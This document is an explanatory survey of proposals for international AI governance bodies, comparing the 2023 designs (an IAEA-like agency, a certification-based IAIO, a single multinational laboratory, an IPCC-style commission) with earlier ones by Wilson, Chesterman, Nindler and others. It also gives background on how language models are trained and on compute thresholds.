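# What the 2023 proposals for international AI institutions added to earlier scholarship

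## Background: the models, the events of 2023 and what counts as new

An international AI institution is an organisation, treaty body or standing arrangement through which states, sometimes with companies, govern artificial intelligence (AI). Plans for such institutions predate the chatbots that brought AI to wide public attention. France and Canada envisaged an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, later collected forty-nine proposals for new bodies. In 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments published many papers, statements and official documents that proposed such institutions or helped prepare for them.

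The 2023 proposals relied on ideas that earlier designs had lacked or left vague. They put the most capable general-purpose models in a separate category, "frontier AI". They called for testing models before release and for rules covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. They assigned work to government institutes with their own technical staff, and they treated AI companies as parties to the arrangements. Some of this may have been a response to what the new language models could do, and some may have been older ideas under new names. To help tell the two apart, this section outlines how the models work, gives a timeline of events, and defines what counts as new.

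### How developers train and release a large language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to do many tasks. The network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

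*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is awkward to use because it only continues text. When asked a question, it may answer or may produce something far from what the user wanted, as OpenAI noted in its announcement *GPT-4*.

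Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described the steps for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model further on these. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers roughly as the trainers would, and then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

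In 2023 post-training seemed to change a model's behaviour much more than its ability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. If most of the ability is there when pre-training ends, a developer has a capable model for some time before anyone else can use it, and tests during that time can still affect the release. OpenAI spent six months refining GPT-4's behaviour and engaged more than fifty experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to elicit harmful behaviour. However, Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from post-training and from the extra computation a model uses while it answers, so less of a model's ability is settled by the end of pre-training than it was in 2023.

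A developer can release a model either by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting people use the model through a website or programming interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. If someone discovers a problem after release, the developer can change or withdraw a model whose weights it has kept, but it cannot control copies that others have downloaded.

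### Foundation models and training compute

Many regulatory texts refer to foundation models, a wider class than language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It acknowledged that the underlying methods had existed for decades, but argued that the scale of recent models and the scope of what they could do were new. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) tried to make the definition usable by regulators. Under its interpretation, a large collection of ordinary web text counts as broad data but a set of weather records does not, and a model that only generates music has too narrow a range of uses to qualify. It still concluded that these concepts were probably too vague for a regulatory definition.

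Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, although "compute" on its own can also mean chips, their speed or computing resources in general. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the US executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (Federal Register, 2023). Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part, and one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The order required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

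The total is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The same order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

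Such a crude measure had some appeal because models had improved with compute in a regular way. OpenAI described the pattern with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI found the constants a, b and c by fitting the curve to small models, and c represents the error that no amount of compute removes. It predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. However, loss is an average over a great deal of text, and OpenAI added that certain abilities remained hard to predict. It also withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could only estimate whether GPT-4 exceeded a given threshold.

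### The institutions that AI proposals copy

Most designs for AI institutions start from an existing organisation in another field. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) named three that came up often: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and CERN. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the other common model.

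The IAEA checks that states do not use peaceful nuclear programmes to make weapons. A state declares the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the declaration, partly by sending inspectors. In 2010 it had about 245 inspectors, who went on some 2,000 missions a year. ICAO, established by a 1944 convention, helps governments agree on technical standards for aviation, which they then write into their own rules, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also audits how well governments supervise aviation, but it does not inspect airlines or airports. The IPCC assesses the state of climate science for governments without telling them what policy to adopt. CERN is a particle physics laboratory that its member states finance together.

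A call for "an IAEA for AI" therefore implies inspectors with a right of entry, while a call for "an IPCC for AI" implies a committee of scientists writing reports. All four organisations have states as members, and companies cannot join any of them.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so the launch mainly made existing technology visible to more people. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) recalls that the public took to it at record speed. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 per cent.

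Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for new regulatory authorities and oversight and tracking of "large pools of computational capability". These requests were mostly to national governments and the laboratories.

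Calls for an international body reached the general press in April. Marcus and Reuel made one in The Economist, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they wanted a neutral, non-profit agency supported by governments, large technology companies, universities and others, and cited the IAEA, with its inspection rights, as one precedent and ICAO as a milder one. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, noted on 21 April that the Financial Times had published a piece the week before about putting some AI research under an intergovernmental organisation. Inspection, common standards and joint research had therefore all been raised in the press within six weeks of GPT-4's release.

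On 22 May three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Two longer papers appeared in July, *Frontier AI Regulation* and the study of international institutions that Ho summarised on 11 July. That month, seven leading AI companies also agreed voluntary safeguards with the US government. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, followed on 16 August.

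Governments produced most of the autumn's documents. In October China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the G7 group of rich democracies issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The US executive order came on 30 October. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as Werner notes in an update to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Executive Order* (2023).

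The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI and promised to cooperate further on them. A statement to the UK Parliament listed two longer-lasting results: a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the launch of a British AI Safety Institute to test models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed safety testing with ten AI companies, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

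### When an idea counts as new

France and Canada already had a panel in mind in 2018, so the new models may not account for everything in the 2023 proposals, despite the speed of events that year. A stricter test of novelty separates three cases. A feature of the proposals is new in idea if no earlier writing on AI governance contains it. It is new in application if people knew it earlier, for example from plans for national regulation, but first applied it to an international AI institution in 2023. It is renamed if earlier designs for international AI institutions already had it and only the label changed.

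Drug approval gives a simple example. In the United States, a 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a directive that barred branded medicines from the market in any member state until that state had authorised them. The directive's requirement of authorisation before sale counts as new in application, because national law had contained it for decades. Someone who compared the directive only with earlier international agreements might mistake the requirement for an invention of 1965. The European Medicines Agency is an example of renaming. It took that name in 2004 but had existed since 1995 as the European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products.

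A change classed as new in application can still be large, because moving a rule from the national to the international level can take a good deal of invention. Under the 1965 directive, each member state still judged each medicine for itself. That changed for some medicines only in 1995, when a European agency began to assess them once for the whole Union and governments had to accept judgements their own officials had not made alone.

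Judging what was new in the 2023 proposals requires separating earlier plans for international AI institutions from earlier proposals for domestic regulation. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes five approaches to governing AI globally, only two of which create new international bodies. Another relies on national regulation whose effects spill across borders, and the review's examples include a US "AI Control Council" and a National Algorithms Safety Board. Several of the 2023 ideas had already appeared in domestic proposals. For example, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to show that they met the rules before putting them on the market. A 2023 paper that gave a similar check to an international body would look original compared with earlier plans for international institutions, but much less so compared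 with the draft AI Act. If the two literatures were merged, however, any idea with a domestic precedent would count as old, even if giving the task to an international body was new.

This comparison goes by function (who does what, to whom, when and with what consequence) because names can mislead. The 2018 panel and the "Commission on Frontier AI" that Ho and others proposed in 2023 would both have assessed the science and informed policymakers, so in that respect the commission is the panel under a new name. Its focus on frontier models is a separate component and has to be judged separately. Conversely, a familiar word such as "oversight" can stay in use while its meaning changes from a vague hope to a rule with a specific number.

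"New in idea" is the hardest verdict to establish, because a single overlooked paper can overturn it. The verdict covers only AI governance. Long before anyone proposed examining AI models, governments examined medicines and aircraft before use, but an idea taken from those fields in 2023 would still count as new if no one had already applied it to AI.

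## What proposals for international AI institutions contained before 2023

Researchers published at least a dozen designs for international AI institutions in the ten years before ChatGPT. Many of these addressed AI that did not exist yet, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the full range of human cognitive abilities, or a superintelligence far beyond it. Others dealt with AI in general, from self-driving cars to weapons. Many authors modeled their designs on nuclear precedents, some on a failed American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology and others on the IAEA.

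### A single international project

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied it for lessons about AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarises their findings. They found that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led great powers to discuss proposals that would normally have looked naive. Support then faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Their study is a history rather than a design for AI institutions, but it concludes that a crisis can briefly make radical institutions thinkable. Hatz also cites a less encouraging reading, in which the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance. Any country behind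 in AI could object to an AI monopoly for the same reason.

According to *International AI Institutions*, Dewey suggested an AI equivalent of the plan, a joint international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development. The project would have to distinguish hazardous from ordinary development and prevent everyone else from doing the hazardous kind. Dewey admitted that the idea might be politically intractable.

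Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under which a special United Nations agency would build the world's "first and only AGI". Countries would share the costs, as they had for the International Space Station, and the builders would have to consider safety at every level. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared that states would cut corners on safety to reach AGI before their rivals. They did not expect mutual deterrence to prevent a catastrophe, because AGI would give a hostile state many more options than nuclear weapons do, such as working out how to wreck a rival's economy. They also noted that technology companies were behind the breakthroughs of the time, and thought competition would tempt some of them to compromise on safety, but their plan relied on countries to supply the agency's resources.

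Some proposals were for joint laboratories with no monopoly and no powers over other developers. In a 2019 submission to a UN panel on digital cooperation, Kemp and others proposed a UN AI Research Organisation that would build AI in the public interest and perhaps also do basic research under the safest possible conditions. Slusallek's "CERN for AI" would have let data and knowledge flow freely among its collaborators.

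### Agencies to police other developers

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy recommended several layers of protection rather than a joint project alone, so that one layer could make up for the failure of another. One layer was a "global watchdog agency" that would track AGI programmes and have legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts. They were less sure about outright bans, because they found it a compelling argument that a ban might attract the curious and that changing researchers' norms could work better. Turchin and others had fewer reservations, and described their UN-backed AI-control agency as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI".

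In 2019, Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency whose aim was taken almost word for word from the IAEA's statute. The statute commits the IAEA to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and Nindler replaced "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence". The new agency would draft safety protocols and carry out a treaty on safe AI research and development. Nindler cited the IAEA's inspections and the commission preparing for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests as precedents. The UN Security Council could back the agency with force in extreme cases. Whitfield proposed a separate inspectorate, mainly for military AI, under a framework convention like the one on climate change.

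A weakness of the nuclear model is that AI had no agreed equivalent to the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors can weigh and count. Chesterman (2021) acknowledged in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas AI is "an amorphous term" with a very wide range of applications. The IAEA also gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and obtained stronger means of verification only in 1997.

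Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, nevertheless thought the IAEA was the best available model. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce a few global "red lines" and leave most regulation to states and industry standards. The main red line would forbid the weaponisation of AI. In the narrow sense, this meant a ban on autonomous weapons that people do not meaningfully control. In a broader sense, it also ruled out developing any AI that carried "a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". Another red line would require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that nobody could trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer.

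Compliance would therefore depend largely on tracing. AI systems might have to identify themselves, or carry a digital signature in their code that nobody may remove, much as aircraft carry transponders. Some developers would evade such rules, so the regime would also need a "forensic capability" to identify who was responsible for a rogue system. Chesterman called this task challenging and perhaps impossible. The agency would collect and share information about rogue systems, as the IAEA has done for illicit nuclear material since 1995. States would notify it of emergencies that threatened other countries. A board of member states would supervise its work, and industry, academics and activists would have some way to take part. Apart from the red line on uncontrollable AI, the agency would use most of these powers only after someone had deployed a system.

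### Wilson's permits and registered laboratories

The earliest of these designs, Wilson's 2013 *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, has some of the most detailed rules. It proposes one treaty for nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. Wilson thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate risk of global catastrophe and that AI would pose one later. Wilson favored a single treaty because the three fields would increasingly overlap and because states could add further technologies without negotiating a new agreement each time.

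Under Wilson's proposal, states would be the parties and an international body of experts would be the regulator. Wilson modeled this body on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under powers granted by legislation. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. The body could require permits, restrict products, demand impact statements or ban a technology altogether, but a vote of the member states could overrule it.

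The body would act when the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. Wilson took this standard from a European Commission document on the precautionary principle, under which governments may or should act against a serious hazard even while the science is uncertain. Wilson's example was swarms of microscopic robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found reasonable grounds for concern, every member state might have to regulate the robots, or prohibit them until researchers knew more. The treaty could then place the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to rebut the concern before going any further.

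For risks that cannot be estimated even after extensive research, Wilson suggested guarding against the worst case as long as the cost was modest. The example for AI was an approved failsafe mechanism in any superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons.

To check compliance, Wilson proposed that laboratories whose research met "a certain threshold of danger", set by the experts, could be required to register internationally, report regulated activities they were conducting or planning, and open their records to international inspectors. Wilson adapted these duties from a 2002 American law on food facilities. Laboratories that broke the safety rules would pay substantial fines, and governments would be liable for significant damage resulting from their own poor regulation. Another body could make researchers remove sensitive details from their papers before publication.

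Wilson justified this outside scrutiny by arguing that scientists who assess their own work have an interest in the answer. Physicists at CERN had judged the safety of their own particle collider, the Large Hadron Collider, and outsiders had tried and failed to impose oversight. The same argument applies to an AI company that tests its own model, although Wilson did not make that comparison.

Wilson and Baum (2013) put the case to a wider readership in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, published through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). They considered giving the task to the UN Environment Programme, but AI and engineered viruses seemed to fall outside its mandate. They called a new international body "perhaps the best option" and said it would begin by exploring the benefits, risks and ethics of the technologies.

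### Forums, panels and voluntary standards

Some scholars doubted that states would accept an inspectorate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) revised the pair's 2018 plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. The organisation would serve as a forum for discussion and, at first, issue only non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards to help governments write their own rules. It would cover all kinds of AI, so no particular system or event would trigger its work.

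Erdélyi and Goldsmith chose this design after weighing binding law against looser arrangements. They saw a case for binding law because violations would be hard to detect and strong collective oversight would probably become indispensable in the long run. But states would hesitate to give up authority over a field that touched on national security, or to share information about it, and nobody could yet foresee which problems a treaty would have to solve. An informal organisation could start quickly and become stricter later, as a loose agreement on tariffs eventually grew into the World Trade Organization. By 2020 they no longer insisted on a new body, because the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun work on AI policy and might take on the role.

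They also gave companies a substantial role. Governments would lead, but industry and universities would contribute from the beginning, because regulators lacked the knowledge and resources to deal with such a complex technology alone. Similarly, Turner used ICANN as a model, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names and involves governments, companies and technical experts in its governance. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that arrangements with this mix of participants were the most common proposal for regulating AI globally. He objected that ICANN only coordinates technical matters, and that an agency with real power would have to rest on the authority of states.

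Kemp and others paid more attention to knowledge. Besides their research organisation, they wanted an intergovernmental panel to measure, track and forecast progress in AI. It would publish a structural assessment every three years and respond to special issues more quickly. A separate body would coordinate existing efforts and encourage treaties on neglected subjects. Fischer and Wenger proposed a neutral hub that would do basic research, study AI's risks and develop norms. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence suggested a coalition to promote emerging technologies "according to democratic norms and values", partly to counter their misuse by authoritarian governments.

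### The designs beside the ideas of 2023

The table compares the main designs with the five ideas in the 2023 proposals. The entries for Dewey, Turchin, Nindler and Kemp are based on the short summaries in *International AI Institutions*, so a dash in those entries means only that the summary doesn't mention the idea.

| Design | Defined class of models | Test before release | Measurable trigger | Government testers | Companies as parties |
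|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | Any technology that could cause a global catastrophe | Permits, and proof from the developer once experts are concerned; no test for AI | "Threshold of danger", without a unit | International experts and inspectors | No; they register and report |
| Dewey | "Hazardous" AI development | – | – | – | – |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | AGI | Safety measures throughout the UN project | None | UN agency and global watchdog | No; countries supply the resources |
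| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018 and 2020 | None; all AI | None | None | None | They take part, but governments lead |
| Turchin and others | – | – | – | UN-backed control agency | – |
| Nindler, 2019 | AI research and development | Safety protocols | – | International agency on the IAEA model | – |
| Kemp and others, 2019 | – | – | – | International panel that tracks progress | – |
| Chesterman, 2021 | Autonomous weapons and "uncontainable" AI | None | None | Forensic work on rogue systems | No; the agency would involve them |

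Ten years before the Bletchley Park summit, Wilson had already proposed that developers need advance approval at the international level. They would have to obtain a permit or answer an expert body's concerns before they continued. Wilson did not describe how anyone would examine an AI system to decide whether to approve it. Wilson's "threshold of danger" would work like later compute thresholds, since a facility above it would have to register, give notice and accept inspection, but Wilson left the experts to decide where to set the threshold and what it should measure.

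Proposals before 2023 also discussed companies. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy treated them as leading developers, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted their help in making the rules. But these texts did not propose that companies sign commitments of their own alongside governments.

Several designs also placed technical experts in international bodies, but none of the designs in the table is known to include a national institute that tests models and shares the results with its counterparts abroad. Some of what the designs lacked existed elsewhere before 2023, in domestic proposals for approving algorithms, in research on tracking computing power and in Whittlestone and Clark's plan for governments to monitor AI themselves.

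The early designs are weakest on precision. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, drawing on Abbott and Snidal, judge how "hard" a law is by how precise it is, how binding it is and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. The proposed enforcement agencies would have had a great deal of authority, backed in Nindler's proposal by the Security Council. But they covered "hazardous", "unlawful" or "uncontainable" AI, terms too vague for an official to determine whether a particular model was covered.

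### What an agency would have done about GPT-4

Suppose Chesterman's agency had existed, with the United States as a member, when OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training, months before releasing the model.

The agency would first have needed to learn of the model, and Chesterman's plan did not require OpenAI to report it. He considered a register of AI systems but rejected it as unworkable at scale because it might extend to every computer program. That objection is sound if the rules cannot separate a few important models from ordinary software, but limiting the register to a defined class of models would have answered it. The plan required states to notify the agency of emergencies, although this would not have covered a finished training run.

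If the agency had heard of GPT-4 anyway, it would have had to decide whether the model posed "a real risk of being uncontrollable". Chesterman did not specify a test for this, the evidence a company must supply or an official who would rule on individual systems. In 2021, he saw no immediate danger of uncontrollable AI. He thought the most realistic prospect was that states would agree on the principle of human control and periodically review progress towards general AI to see whether research needed limits. One of those reviews might have discussed GPT-4, but the plan did not tie their timing to the completion of a model.

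The release of GPT-4 would not have broken any rule. Anyone could trace the model to OpenAI, so the forensic experts would have had nothing to investigate. The agency Chesterman proposed might have issued safety standards, but the IAEA standards he took as his example are not binding. The outside experts who tested the model would still have reported only to OpenAI.

Nindler's agency might have had more to do, because its protocols would have applied to research and development as well as to finished products. Whether they covered GPT-4 would have depended on their terms. The outline in *International AI Institutions* does not indicate which training runs the protocols would cover, whether inspectors would visit when a run ended, or what they would measure to evaluate a chatbot, a task the threat of force would not have helped with.

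Wilson's treaty comes closest to an answer. If the experts had placed the training of large language models above their threshold of danger, OpenAI might have had to register its facilities, announce the training run in advance and open its records. If they had then found reasonable grounds for concern, OpenAI might have had to rebut them before releasing the model. But the experts would first have had to conclude, before GPT-4 existed, that a program for predicting text belonged under the same rules as a laboratory that handles deadly viruses. Wilson could refer to an established scale of laboratory containment for viruses, with the most dangerous pathogens at level four, but had no such scale for AI.

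## The institutions proposed in 2023 and what they took from older designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, was the most systematic design of 2023. Its eleven authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They discussed early work at a seminar in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the new models cannot have prompted the whole project. However, they held another seminar in June 2023, and GPT-4 may have influenced the published version considerably.

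### Eight functions and four bodies

Ho and colleagues began by listing eight functions that might need to be performed internationally. Four concern research and the spread of technology: supporting AI safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Existing organisations performed only a few of these functions. For example, the OECD and others had begun to build consensus, and American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already kept some chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Ho and colleagues divided the functions among four bodies and left open whether each would be a new organisation or an extension of an old one.

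The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments, as the IPCC does for climate. Its main difficulty would be a shortage of science to assess. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cited had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was limited and experts disagreed about basic questions. Without a mature discipline behind it, the commission's work would be open to political influence if governments nominated the experts. Ho and colleagues concluded that a broadly representative commission might fail to reach consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels might suit such a fast-moving subject better.

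An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, but states would be harder to persuade to accept stricter monitoring. International standard-setting is also slow, and states might stay out because they feared that others would cheat or that inspectors would learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues also saw a problem of scope, since billions of people already used AI every day and models that had been "frontier" a year earlier were now outdated and widely available.

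The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and supplies it to countries that lack it. It is modeled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help much where people lacked infrastructure and training. They also worried about spreading dangerous technology. The Collaborative might use its systems to defend members against harmful AI, but a system good enough for that would be exceptionally dangerous if malicious actors obtained it.

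The fourth body, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together on the scale of CERN and give them computing power and access to companies' models. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their knowledge is most useful. Companies might also refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. Limiting access could reduce some of this risk. Researchers can test a model's behaviour through a programming interface, and those who study its internal workings need weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model.

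### Certifying countries instead of companies

Ho and colleagues surveyed options. In August, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out one of them in detail. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) for all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI developers, data centres and the regulators themselves.
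2. Each participating state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies. In one version, developers need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

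If a manufacturer designed car brakes using a model trained by a developer in an uncertified country, certified countries would refuse to import the cars, wherever they were built. Manufacturers would then avoid that developer, and the developer's government would have a commercial reason to seek certification.

International agreements often fail at enforcement because each state would rather let others punish an offender. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that enforce the trade bans. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. This stronger version would need more political will at the start, and if a major market left, others might follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in their short summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few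 states could begin without the rest. Harack (2024) adds in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that the scheme does not require a treaty.

The certification model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. ICAO sets aviation standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if their government falls short. To show that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. They also cite compliance with the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures are weak evidence for certification. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years and, as Trager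 and colleagues acknowledge, a country can comply with rules on money laundering without having less of it.

Leaving companies to their national regulators also protects secrets. An international inspector who examined the most advanced developers would learn techniques that rival states want. But the people who write the standards in the first step need some of the same knowledge. To set a compute threshold sensibly, they must know how much a developer can now achieve with a given number of operations, and a company with a more efficient method has a strong reason to hide it.

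The import ban would also need records that follow AI through the supply chain, because customs officers can't see which model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law allows such bans under its exceptions for safety and essential security interests, provided that a state does not discriminate arbitrarily. They concede that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

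### An agency, a stability board and a monopoly

Other 2023 designs were much shorter. In May, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" to oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow before any international body existed. To coordinate the leading developers, the three also suggested that governments could combine them in one project, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. They wanted no licences or audits for models below a significant capability threshold, so the agency would not have covered the products OpenAI was then selling. They considered the risks of existing systems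 similar to those of other internet technologies.

Marcus and Reuel focused on more immediate harms, such as cybercrime and misinformation before the 2024 American election. The Decoder quotes their call for the "immediate development" of an International Agency for AI, which would bring experts together to find technical and political solutions. They referred to the IAEA, but the powers they described were mostly those of a forum.

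Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three bodies in *The AI power paradox*. One would advise governments on the science. Another would monitor AI competition between countries such as the United States and China, as arms control regimes do. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would manage the disruption AI causes. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compares this role to the way financial authorities manage monetary policy. The board could stop companies from moving to wherever the rules were weakest, and block uploads of highly dangerous open models. In October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the two joined five others in a separate call for a scientific panel, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The five included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,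 and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

The most drastic plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), also appeared that month. It proposed a single secure laboratory, run by its member states, that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would forbid everyone else to train models above a compute threshold and would require cloud-computing companies to block such training runs. The consortium would share its results once it had shown them to be safe, beginning with scientific tools such as medical research systems.

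Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would ever agree to this, but they conceded other problems. One central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and safer designs might be less capable. Broad membership would make the ban more effective but the laboratory less secure. As algorithms improved, developers would need less compute for the same ability, so members would have to keep lowering the threshold. *Taking control* (2023) combined the consortium with a global cap on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, cites the consortium, the cap and Trager's scheme.

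The UN advisory body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023, was more cautious. Its interim report in December set out seven functions for global governance, from regular scientific assessment to norms with some means of accountability, but the body did not settle on an institution to carry them out.

### Nearly every form had a forerunner

*International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's review of forty-nine proposals, sorts them into seven models. For almost every well-known design of 2023, the review also lists an earlier proposal of the same kind. The previous section covered all but two of these earlier proposals. The first is Pauwels's proposal for a Global Foresight Observatory to help governments prepare for the effects of new technologies, including AI. The second is Stafford and Trager's 2022 proposal that the leader in AI share technology with countries too far behind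 to catch up, in return for their staying out of the race.

| Model in the review | Earlier design | Design of 2023 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental panel on AI | Commission on Frontier AI | Concentrates on the most capable models |
| Political consensus and norms | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum | Marcus and Reuel's agency | Develops technical tools as well |
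| Coordination of national rules | Kemp and others' coordinating body | Trager and colleagues' IAIO | Certifies states and ties trade to the result |
| Enforcement | Nindler's and Chesterman's agencies | OpenAI's "something like an IAEA" | Uses a threshold of capability or compute |
| Stability and emergencies | Pauwels's observatory | Geotechnology Stability Board | Has powers over companies and open models |
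| Joint research | "CERN for AI"; Dewey's monopoly | AI Safety Project; MAGIC | Studies companies' models; bans rivals above a compute threshold |
| Sharing benefits | Stafford and Trager's bargain | Frontier AI Collaborative | Supplies frontier models with companies' help |

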